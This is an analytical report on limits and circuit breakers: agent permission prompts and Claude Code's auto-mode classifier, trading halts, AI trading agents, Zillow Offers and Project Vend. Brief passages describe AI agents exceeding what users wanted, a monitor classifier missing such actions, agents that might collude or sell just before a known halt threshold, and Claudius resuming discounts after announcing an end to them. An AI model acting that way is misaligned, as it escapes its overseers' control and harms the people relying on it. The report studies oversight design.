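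The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify a change to its product. The fall from 17 to 5 percent is harder to attribute to the artificial conditions, since they were the same early and late in a session.

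Programmers' accounts also suggest that attention fades. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, and 21 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate because it relies on self-reports.

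According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The technology news site The Decoder reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share grows as users gain experience.

Anthropic responded by asking users for approval less often. It introduced "auto mode" in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and in August made it the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a second AI model reviews risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

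The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. The classifier did somewhat worse when Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, missing 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

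Anthropic's auto mode also has "hard denies," which block actions such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside service. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This resembles Citigroup's move from soft to hard blocks, except that PTE compares two numbers, while a hard deny works only if a model recognizes the action.

### Rare and specific confirmations

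These results come mostly from prompts that are frequent, technical and usually harmless. People might respond better to a confirmation that is rare, concerns one specific action and shows its consequence. Some evidence supports this. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests, though they may reject a plan simply because they want a different one. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges.

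Yan (2026) tested this more directly in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with a less encouraging result. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

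| Design | Prompts per person | Out-of-scope requests approved when asked | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model screens actions first | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| User sets rules first | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The two designs with fewer prompts blocked less. Participants who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, so most decisions still went through prompts. They may then have assumed that the rules had already removed the worst requests, although Yan did not test this.

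The experiment is limited because no real money or data was at stake, some of the extra actions were fairly harmless, and the designs differed in more than the number of prompts. Even 18 prompts is far fewer than a programmer may see in a day. The results are still evidence against the idea that fewer, clearer prompts are enough, but they do not refute the case for rare prompts.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that people review a request more closely when it previews the action's effects. Citigroup's second pop-up similarly showed the total value of the orders, and the trader approved them anyway. If PTE had required the trader to retype the intended value in dollars, it could have compared $58 million with $196 billion and automatically refused the order.

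## Market-wide trading halts, 2010 to 2020

The limits at Knight and Citigroup each covered one firm's orders. An exchange can also pause trading for everyone, whether or not any firm is at fault. US regulators rewrote their rules for these pauses after the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share indices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Market-wide rules were then seriously tested in the US in August 2015, in China in January 2016 and in the US again in March 2020.

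### The selling program of May 6, 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the findings' summary.

Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. The E-mini is a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., the value of orders waiting to buy it had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion early that morning. At 2:32, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time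 the sale took.

The 9 percent target was supposed to limit the fund's selling to a small share of the market. But the number of contracts it allowed the program to sell rose with trading volume, which can rise without any new buyers. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If other traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600.

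On May 6, 2010, high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very rapidly and rarely hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts from a selling program and soon began reselling them. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and added only about 200 to their holdings. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, described a loop in which the selling raised volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

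The same fund group had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using both manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, a rate of fewer than 250 a minute. On May 6 the program sold the same number in about 20 minutes, or about 3,750 a minute. A fixed ceiling of 500 contracts a minute would have spread the sale over two and a half hours, however busy the market became.

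Other investors added to the selling pressure. Of the more than 80,000 contracts that investors with a longer-term reason to sell had sold by 2:45, the program accounted for about 35,000. Longer-term buyers had taken only about 50,000. The same program might have done little harm on a calmer afternoon.

### A five-second pause

By 2:45:28 the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day. Terrence Duffy (2010), executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, told a Senate committee that in the moments before that, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of just 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, usually a quarter of a point, briefly widened to 6.5 points.

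CME's software then automatically paused trading for five seconds. This "stop logic" is meant to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. IFM (2011), an educational institute for the futures industry, explained that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place.

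Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and the price stabilized. According to CME Group, it then rose by more than 40 points. The fund's program, which had helped start the fall, kept selling until about 2:51 while prices were climbing, so the recovery did not depend on stopping it.

CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the rally and urged regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere. The software was CME's own, but slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010) also date the rebound from the pause, which came at the day's low. Still, one event cannot show what would have happened without the pause, and buyers might have returned anyway once prices had fallen by more than 5 percent.

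### Trading firms that paused separately

There was no market-wide pause in stock trading that afternoon, and a second crisis hit stocks just as futures began to recover. Many trading firms' own systems paused automatically after sharp price moves. Staff then had to check whether the prices were real, how much the firm stood to lose and whether exchanges might later cancel its trades. Some firms resumed trading with worse prices or smaller orders, and a significant number withdrew completely.

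Each firm had good reason to pause trading, much as it would to use the kill functionality that European rules now require firms to have. But the pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving, many of them stop-loss orders from small investors. The only quotes left for some of those orders were stub quotes, placeholder prices that trading firms post to satisfy a duty to quote when they don't want to trade. Shares traded for as little as a penny and as much as $100,000. The exchanges and FINRA later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 p.m.

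The E-mini recovered after a pause that applied to every trader in it, while separate pauses at many firms made the shortage of buyers worse. The comparison is rough, since exchanges can restart trading in one futures contract more easily than in thousands of stocks. It is still a good reason to consider who else relies on a system before stopping it.

### Price bands

The US had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but none triggered. The lowest threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, and a fall of that size would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m.

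The SEC started with individual shares. From June 2010 a pilot program paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. A pause like this begins only after a trade at a bad price, and a single mistaken trade can trigger it. SEC staff were already considering a "limit up/limit down" procedure, which would prevent such trades. The SEC approved one in 2012, and exchanges began phasing it in during April 2013.

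Under that procedure, no trade in a share may take place outside a band around a reference price, R, which is roughly the average trade price over the previous five minutes. With p as the permitted percentage, the band runs from

R × (1 − p) to R × (1 + p).

For most of the day, shares of most large companies can trade only within 5 percent of their recent average price. If a share has averaged $40, it can trade between $38 and $42. An order to sell at $37.90 cannot execute at that price, so this limit would have prevented the penny trades of 2010. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $38 and stays there for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading in it for at least five minutes.

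The band moves with the average price. If the average falls to $39, the new band runs from $37.05 to $40.95, and a sale at $37.90 becomes possible. A share can therefore lose half its value in a day without a pause if it falls gradually. The band limits how fast the price moves, which gives buyers time to appear and traders time to notice mistakes.

### The 7, 13 and 20 percent thresholds

In April 2013, exchanges lowered the thresholds for halting the whole stock market and began measuring them against the S&P 500's previous close.

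| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 percent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The first two thresholds can each halt the market only once a day. The 7 percent threshold would have triggered in the Flash Crash, when the major indices, already down over 4 percent, dropped a further 5 to 6 percent.

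### August 24, 2015

The price bands had their first severe test on Monday, August 24, 2015, when worries about China sent share prices down sharply at the opening. In their research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. Many securities reopened and soon halted again, so the average was 2.7 halts each.

Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, accounted for most of the halts. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many shares opened late or were halted themselves, so the firms could not accurately value the baskets or trade them. Many firms stopped quoting prices, and the funds fell much further than the shares they held. One fund that held the S&P 500 companies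 in equal amounts briefly lost about 40 percent.

A pause in one security made it harder to price others. When exchanges later amended the rules, they focused on how trading restarts, for example by giving the main exchange more time to find buyers before it reopens a share.

The market-wide breaker did not trigger. At its low, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down nearly 8 percent, but the index itself showed a fall of only a little over 5 percent, partly because it still used Friday's prices for shares that had not yet started trading. These old prices made the trigger for the entire market less sensitive when it might have been needed, much as missing prices disabled a warning about one basket at Citigroup.

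### China, January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall would close the market for the day.

On January 4, the first trading day of the year, the index reached the first threshold soon after 1 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the index reached the second threshold within about seven minutes. On January 7, it fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of the opening. After the halt, it fell the remaining 2 percentage points in a minute or two, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four days of trading.

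The regulator's spokesman said the breaker was not the main cause of the fall but had a "magnet effect", in which some investors sold early and pushed the index towards the threshold. Investors also had reason to sell that week because the currency was weakening, factory data was poor, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. However, only 2 percentage points separated the threshold for a short pause from the threshold for closing the market, so sellers returning from the first halt could see that the market might close within minutes.

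### March 2020

As the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7 percent threshold on four days in March 2020, triggering the first market-wide halts in the US since 1997.

| Date | Time of halt | Change in the S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index never fell 13 percent, although on March 16 it came within a percentage point of doing so. A working group of exchanges and other market participants studied the four halts and reported in 2021 that they had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. Its members had helped design and run the system they were evaluating. The closing prices alone are less favorable, because on three of the four days the market ended below the level at which it had halted.

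That is a poor reason to call the halts a failure, though. Investors were learning about a real threat to the economy, which a pause could not remove. In the Flash Crash, prices had fallen largely because buyers were missing for a few minutes. A short pause is much better suited to a temporary lack of buyers than to bad economic news.

### The magnet effect

A simple calculation shows how a breaker could hasten the fall it is meant to interrupt. Suppose an investor has to sell some shares and would rather do so gradually. Selling everything now would cost her d, as a percentage of the shares' value, because hurried sales get worse prices. If she waits, there is a probability p that the market will halt before she finishes, and being stuck would cost her c. She should sell now if

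p × c > d.

Suppose selling now costs a trader 0.5 percent. If a halt would close the market until the next day, being stuck might cost her 3 percent, and she should sell as soon as the probability of a halt exceeds one in six. Her sale pushes the price closer to the threshold that triggers the halt, which raises that probability for everyone else. If the halt would last only 15 minutes and cost her 0.3 percent, waiting is cheaper even if she is certain that the halt will come.

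Avanidhar Subrahmanyam developed the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In his model, traders who fear a halt trade earlier, which can make prices more volatile and the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. In their model, the most optimistic investors borrow to buy shares. They cut their holdings as the threshold approaches because they could not reduce their debts while the market was closed. Prices fall further than they would have without the breaker, and volatility rises near the threshold.

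The evidence from real markets is mixed. David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share's price could move by at most 7 percent a day. They found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, a pattern called the magnet effect, but saw only weak evidence of it near the lower limit. If panicked sellers caused the effect, it should be strong near the lower limit too. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into an auction lasting a few minutes and then resumed trading.

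The American evidence is inconclusive. On October 27, 1997, under earlier rules, a fall in the Dow halted the market for half an hour. About 25 minutes after trading resumed, the Dow reached the next threshold and the market closed early, much as in China in 2016. In March 2020, trading resumed after four halts without the S&P 500 reaching the second threshold. On March 16, the index fell 7 percent within about a second of the opening, so investors had hardly any time to react to a nearby threshold before the halt.

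Researchers also have trouble separating the effect from ordinary selling. Prices that reach a threshold are, almost by definition, already falling hard, so a fall that speeds up near 7 percent may reflect worse news. A convincing test needs similar falls in a market without the threshold, and those are rare. On balance, the results fit the calculation above. People seem to have little reason to rush before a short halt with an orderly restart, but a strong reason when a nearby threshold would shut the market for the day.

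### AI trading agents that act alike

Investors who rush to sell before a halt do not need to coordinate, because each responds to the same number. The Bank of England is concerned that AI agents could similarly act alike without coordinating. Jonathan Hall raised the issue in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) as an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system. According to a summary by the newsletter FIN, he warned that deep-learning trading agents could make markets brittle and highly correlated.

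The Bank of England began to study the problem more directly in 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a workshop on how automation, speed and shared technology could spread stress between firms. In April, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). She said tests would focus on "herding" that could make a sell-off worse (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

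Breeden (2026) went further in *Agents of change*, a speech on June 30 to a European Central Bank conference in Sintra, Portugal. She said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but this could change quickly. If agents responded similarly to the same triggers, she said, they could amplify volatility in markets already under stress. Regulators therefore had to ask whether the financial system could observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm could manage its own models.

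Breeden suggested that simulations could explore "guardrails", analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a threshold or say who would operate the switch. The Bank is working on the simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. In Project Logos, they place AI agents in a simulated market to learn which design features lead to herding. They could also test whether an agent's goals can take public policy into account.

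Officials have continued to raise concerns but have not settled on a design. On November 12, Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reported a further warning from Hall, which now included collusion between agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks later, noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, whether alone or in groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to grow along with agents' authority, though it considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited so far.

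A survey by the Bank and the FCA supports that view. Of the firms that completed it in full, 80 percent had agents that supported human decisions, 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports 105 full responses, which it says do not represent the whole sector.

Existing market-wide breakers would already halt trading if AI agents caused a steep fall in share prices, because the breakers respond to prices regardless of who is selling. A switch that stopped only AI agents would be harder to build, because exchanges would need a reliable label on every order from an agent. The switch would also remove any agents that were buying, which could deepen the fall, as happened in the second crisis of May 6, 2010, when automated buyers left while sell orders kept coming. If the switch's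 threshold were public, agents might learn to sell just before it was reached.

Price thresholds also cannot be used where there is no market price, as with bank deposits. The Financial Policy Committee is concerned that agents could speed up movements of deposits. In the US, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr has warned that agents acting for ordinary customers could accelerate bank runs, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. A bank could instead cap total withdrawals per hour, but customers who expected withdrawals to reach the cap would have a reason to withdraw first.

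## Zillow Offers and pricing software without working limits

Circuit breakers suit shares because the market sets new prices for them every second. A house may go ten years between sales, so a company that buys houses in bulk has to trust its own estimates of their value, and may wait months to learn that it paid too much. Zillow, an American property website, bought about 15,000 houses this way in the first nine months of 2021. In November it announced a $304 million write-down on houses it expected to sell for less than they had cost, and closed its house-buying business.

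### How Zillow made an offer

Zillow has published a free estimate of home values, the Zestimate, since 2006. In April 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought houses for cash, repaired them and resold them. Companies that do this are called iBuyers, short for instant buyers. Opendoor was the largest.

The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by investors who later sued Zillow, describes how the company made offers on houses. This part is mostly plain description, though the complaint argues one side's case. An owner who liked the Zestimate could ask for an offer. Zillow's pricing specialists adjusted the figure, and further models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. The initial offer was the price at which Zillow expected to resell the house. A renovation team then listed the repairs the house needed, and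 Zillow subtracted their cost to reach a final offer. An owner who accepted could choose a closing date between 7 and 90 days away.

Every purchase therefore depended on a forecast. Zillow Group (2021) said on its third-quarter earnings call that it had needed to predict prices three to six months ahead. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said he had wanted the company to earn money as a dealer rather than by betting on house prices. The company aimed to stay within 2 percent of breakeven on the houses it sold.

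*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found that iBuyers earned a spread of about 5 percent between buying and selling prices, so a forecast 5 percent too high would use up the whole spread. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65 percent for houses already listed for sale and 7.26 percent for all others. Half the errors in the second group were larger than that, which is about $29,000 on a $400,000 house. The specialists and the inspection should have caught some of these errors.

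### How buying sped up in 2021

In 2019 Barton set a goal of buying and selling 5,000 houses a month. The pandemic interrupted Zillow's purchases in 2020, and it bought only 4,162 houses that year. In February 2021 it began to treat the Zestimate as an initial cash offer on more than 500,000 properties in 20 markets, according to Claims Journal's *Zillow’s Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021).

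Zillow then reported a record profit of $52 million for the first quarter and, according to Fortune (2022), pushed its house buying "into overdrive". Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, confirmed on the earnings call that the company had decided to speed up its purchases because of the first quarter's results. Zillow bought 3,800 houses in the second quarter, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). Michigan Public (2021) reported that it bought 9,680 in the third quarter and sold only 3,032.

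Zillow Group's *Reported Consolidated Results* show that its inventory of unsold houses grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September 2021. Zillow borrowed much of the money for these houses. Its *Form 10-Q* shows that the amount drawn on its credit facilities rose from $670 million to $2.67 billion.

On October 18, Zillow said it would make no new acquisitions for the rest of the year, and blamed a backlog of renovations. On November 2, Zillow Group (2021) announced the $304 million write-down and said it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its jobs. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had not yet finished buying.

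Zillow owned about 9,800 houses at that point and had contracts to buy 8,200 more (Kahn, 2021, *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*). Those contracts were actions in flight, like the refunds waiting at the payment service in the hypothetical shop. The October pause stopped new offers but did not affect contracts that owners had already signed, which accounted for nearly half of the expected loss. Together, the two amounts average roughly $31,000 per house across all 18,000 houses.

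Write-downs for 2021 came to $407.9 million, somewhat less than the company had feared, although the segment that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax.

### How an unbiased model can overpay every time

An iBuyer has a problem even in a calm market, because the owner decides whether to accept. Suppose that every house is worth $400,000 and the model's offer is either $415,000 or $385,000, with equal chance. Across all offers, the average error is

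½ × (+$15,000) + ½ × (−$15,000) = $0.

A test on every house in the city would find the model unbiased. But suppose the owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that value. The company then buys only at $415,000, so

average error on accepted offers = +$15,000.

Out of 1,000 offers, the company makes 500 purchases and overpays by $7.5 million in total. The size of the errors hurts the company even when they average out to zero. With a better model that had errors of $5,000, the company would still overpay by $5,000 on every purchase.

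Real owners differ, and many would give up some money for a quick and certain sale. An owner willing to give up $20,000 accepts both offers, and on those houses the errors do cancel out. The loss then depends on the share of owners who hold out for a high offer:

| Owners who accept only high offers | Offers accepted | Average overpayment per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $0 |
| Half | 75% | $5,000 |
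| Four in five | 60% | $10,000 |
| All | 50% | $15,000 |

Economists call this adverse selection. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers' prices followed a simple formula based on a house's recorded features. This makes pricing fast, but the formula leaves out things that are hard to record and that the owner knows about, such as a damp smell or a noisy neighbor. In a broadcast by the radio station WCBE, Gregor Matvos, one of the researchers, compared this to the used-car market, where buyers risk ending up with the lemons. Zhang, Lu and Gui add in *iBuyer vs Agent* that these companies often rely on what the seller reports about the house to calculate an offer.

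iBuyers can protect themselves by operating where the errors are small, and Buchak and colleagues found that they did choose markets where houses sell quickly and pricing models are accurate. An article by Stanford GSB, the university's business school, notes that the researchers used data from 2013 to 2018, so they described the problem before Zillow expanded. Charging a fee or lowering every offer also helps, but it drives away owners who would have accepted a fair price. A company trying to buy 5,000 houses a month has a strong reason not to do it.

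Because owners choose which offers to accept, the company buys more homes when its model overestimates how fast prices are rising. Owners rush to accept those offers, and they turn down the low offers that result when the model underestimates. This selection alone cannot explain Zillow's 2021 losses, because it presumably also affected the company's profitable quarters.

### What went wrong with the prices

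Barton blamed unpredictable prices. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," he said on the call, as quoted by Inman, a property news site. Parker said that in the first half of 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow's models had forecast, which made its purchases look cheap. In the second half, prices rose much more slowly, and the forecasts were too high.

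Zillow could lose money even while prices were rising. Suppose a model predicts that a $400,000 house will gain 1.5 percent a month for five months, but it gains only 0.5 percent a month. The company expects to sell for about $430,900 and gets about $410,100, a shortfall of nearly $21,000. This is close to concept drift, because the relationship between a house's characteristics, including its location, and its price five months later had changed.

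The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Zillow's competitors faced the same slowdown and lost much less. Opendoor lost $56.8 million in the quarter and the smaller Offerpad lost $15.3 million, according to RealTrends, while Zillow's homes segment lost $422 million before tax. The comparison is rough because the companies bought in different places and at different times.

Bank of America's analysts looked at more than 300 houses that Zillow had for sale. Kahn reports that the houses Zillow bought in Austin had gained an average of 27 percent a year since their previous sales, while prices in the city had risen about 6 percent a year. Zillow was listing them for 7 percent less than it had paid. The sample may exaggerate the problem, because good houses sell first and those still on the market are probably worse than average.

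The investors suing Zillow blame management. A district judge's order, reproduced in the company's petition to the US Supreme Court (Zillow Group, 2026), summarizes their allegations. Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to catch up. Purchasing managers applied "overlays" that raised the model's offers by as much as 7 percent, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow told investors that better pricing models and strong demand had caused the increase.

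In the selection example, an overlay like this, at 7 percent or $28,000, would raise offers of $415,000 and $385,000 to $443,000 and $413,000. Both would then exceed the house's true value, so even the best-informed owners would accept every offer. Purchases would double from 500 to 1,000, the average overpayment would rise from $15,000 to $28,000, and the total overpayment would rise from $7.5 million to $28 million.

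These remain allegations. In September 2025 an appeals court upheld a ruling that investors could sue as a group, but no court has decided whether their account is true, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date of September 2027. Some press reports are consistent with the allegations. Inman (2021) reports that a Zillow employee in southern California told Business Insider that "No one pumped the brakes". The employee said Zillow was buying 74 percent of the houses whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50 to 60 percent. Barton put the share at about 10 percent of serious sellers. He was describing the whole business since its launch and may have counted requests differently, so both figures could be accurate.

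### Backlogs and late results

Renovation problems worsened Zillow's position. Zillow said it had overestimated how quickly it could expand its operations, at a time when builders were scarce. The investors claim that Project Ketchup also cut the amount of work Zillow gave contractors and the rates it paid, and that many contractors responded by taking on less work or refusing new jobs.

The delay undermined the forecasts, whoever was to blame for it. At the third quarter's rate of sale, Zillow would have needed almost ten months to sell 9,800 houses, but it had built the business on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. The company could sell faster when it had to, and revenue from house sales nearly tripled in the fourth quarter as it wound the business down.

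The delay also meant that Zillow couldn't use the selling price of a house bought in July to change its offers in August, because the house might not sell until November or later. The results it did have were misleading. Its profit margin looked best in the second quarter, just as it was signing the contracts that would lose money. It made 5.76 percent on the houses it sold that quarter, most of which it had bought earlier and, as it turned out, cheaply.

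Other evidence was available sooner. Owners accept or refuse an offer within days, and a sudden rise in acceptances should make a buyer suspect its own prices. When owners refused Zillow's offers and later sold to someone else, the sale prices could have shown whether those offers were too low. A company has a selection problem if its refused offers are a little low and its accepted ones a little high, and it also has a forecasting problem if nearly all of its offers are high. Zillow could have made these comparisons with simple arithmetic, and statistical tests for drift can add to them.

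On the public evidence, the slowdown in prices probably explains why so many houses lost money, and the decision to buy faster explains most of the size of the loss. If Zillow had bought 3,800 houses in the third quarter, as it did in the second, it would have bought 5,880 fewer. At $31,000 per house, its loss would have been about $180 million smaller, not counting the contracts it signed for later purchases. The overlays alleged by the investors, if proven, may have contributed to both problems.

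### A limit on purchases or inventory

A limit on overlays would have been more useful than a ceiling on the price of each house. A price ceiling would have done little because Zillow relied on its own model to value houses, and an offer based on an inflated forecast would have passed a check based on the same forecast. An overlay limit compares the offer with the model's output, so nobody needs to know the house's true value. If managers could have added at most 2 percent without outside approval, the limit would have blocked a 7 percent overlay on the first day.

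An aggregate limit on houses would have bound during the summer. If Zillow held about 9,800 at the end of September, its holdings at the start of July were roughly

9,800 − (9,680 − 3,032) ≈ 3,150.

Zillow's inventory then grew by an average of 72 houses a day. It would have reached a ceiling of 5,000 houses after about 26 days, in late July, or somewhat later if purchases accelerated during the quarter. Zillow did not announce its pause until October 18.

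Such a ceiling would have to count contracts as well as completed purchases. Otherwise Zillow could own 5,000 houses and be obliged to buy 8,000 more that were under contract. Some of Knight's position limits had the same weakness because they did not count orders still waiting in the market. With contracts included, Zillow would have reached the ceiling in July at the latest. A loss of $31,000 on each of 5,000 houses is $155 million, compared with the $544 million to $569 million that Zillow expected in November.

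The company's own target could have served as an earlier trigger. It allowed results to vary by 2 percent either side of breakeven, and the second quarter's 5.76 percent was almost three times that. This was evidence that the models could not forecast prices as accurately as the business needed, but it was easy to take as a sign of success because the error happened to be profitable. A rule that froze the pace of buying whenever a quarter's result fell outside that range, in either direction, would have applied as soon as staff had calculated the second quarter's result, before most of the third quarter's purchases.

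The target didn't block anything, much like the $2 million limit on Knight's 33 Account. Zillow also had a commercial reason to avoid a firm cap. Barton said the business could be consistently profitable only at a much larger scale, so a cap of 5,000 houses would have kept it too small to succeed. That is a reason to raise the cap in steps, as sales of the houses bought at each level show the results, but doing so would have been too slow for a race with Opendoor.

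### The $23 million biology book

Zillow's software depended on a forecast, but prices can rise out of control without one. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen wrote on his blog that a researcher in his laboratory had tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Used copies on Amazon started at about $35. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper for $1.73 million.

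Eisen watched the prices for several days and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, just low enough to be cheapest. The second seller then set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own a copy and planned to buy the first seller's if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin. Each rule makes sense if the other price stays still. Together, they raise the second seller's price each day by a factor of

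0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

After n rounds, a starting price P has become P × 1.268ⁿ, so it doubles about every three days. From a hypothetical starting price of $100, it would develop like this:

| Rounds | Second seller's price |
|---|---|
| 10 | about $1,100 |
| 20 | about $11,600 |
| 30 | about $125,000 |
| 40 | about $1.35 million |
| 52 | about $23.4 million |

The actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day, the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, evidently because someone had noticed. The second seller's program then set its price at $134.97, 1.27 times as much.

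A ceiling in either program would have held both prices down. If the first seller's price had been capped at $500, it would have reached the cap in about a week from a $100 start, and the second seller's price would have settled at $635. A limit on the size of each change would have been much weaker. Prices rose about 27 percent a day, so a rule rejecting changes of more than 30 percent would have allowed every increase on the way to $23 million.

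The sellers probably lost little more than the chance to sell a book, because no sensible customer would pay such a price. A loop that pushed prices down would be more dangerous. If the two factors multiplied to 0.95, the price would halve about every two weeks, and customers would buy at the low price. A seller therefore needs a minimum price as well as a maximum.

### Claude's shop

In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The AI agent, nicknamed Claudius, was responsible for buying stock and setting prices. It could search for suppliers, talk to customers on the office messaging system and change the prices at the checkout. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, helped with the project, and its staff did the physical work.

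By Anthropic's own account, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The largest drop came after customers became interested in tungsten cubes, and Claudius bought a batch and sold it for less than it had paid. Claudius also offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. It also missed easy profits, such as an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online.

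Claudius had instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Neither stopped it from selling individual items at a loss. The main reason the loss was small was the shop's small size, which acted as a crude aggregate limit.

Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025, with newer Claude models and better tools. The inventory system now showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and new instructions required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The model, tools and procedures all changed, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, but Anthropic thought the required checks were among the most useful changes.

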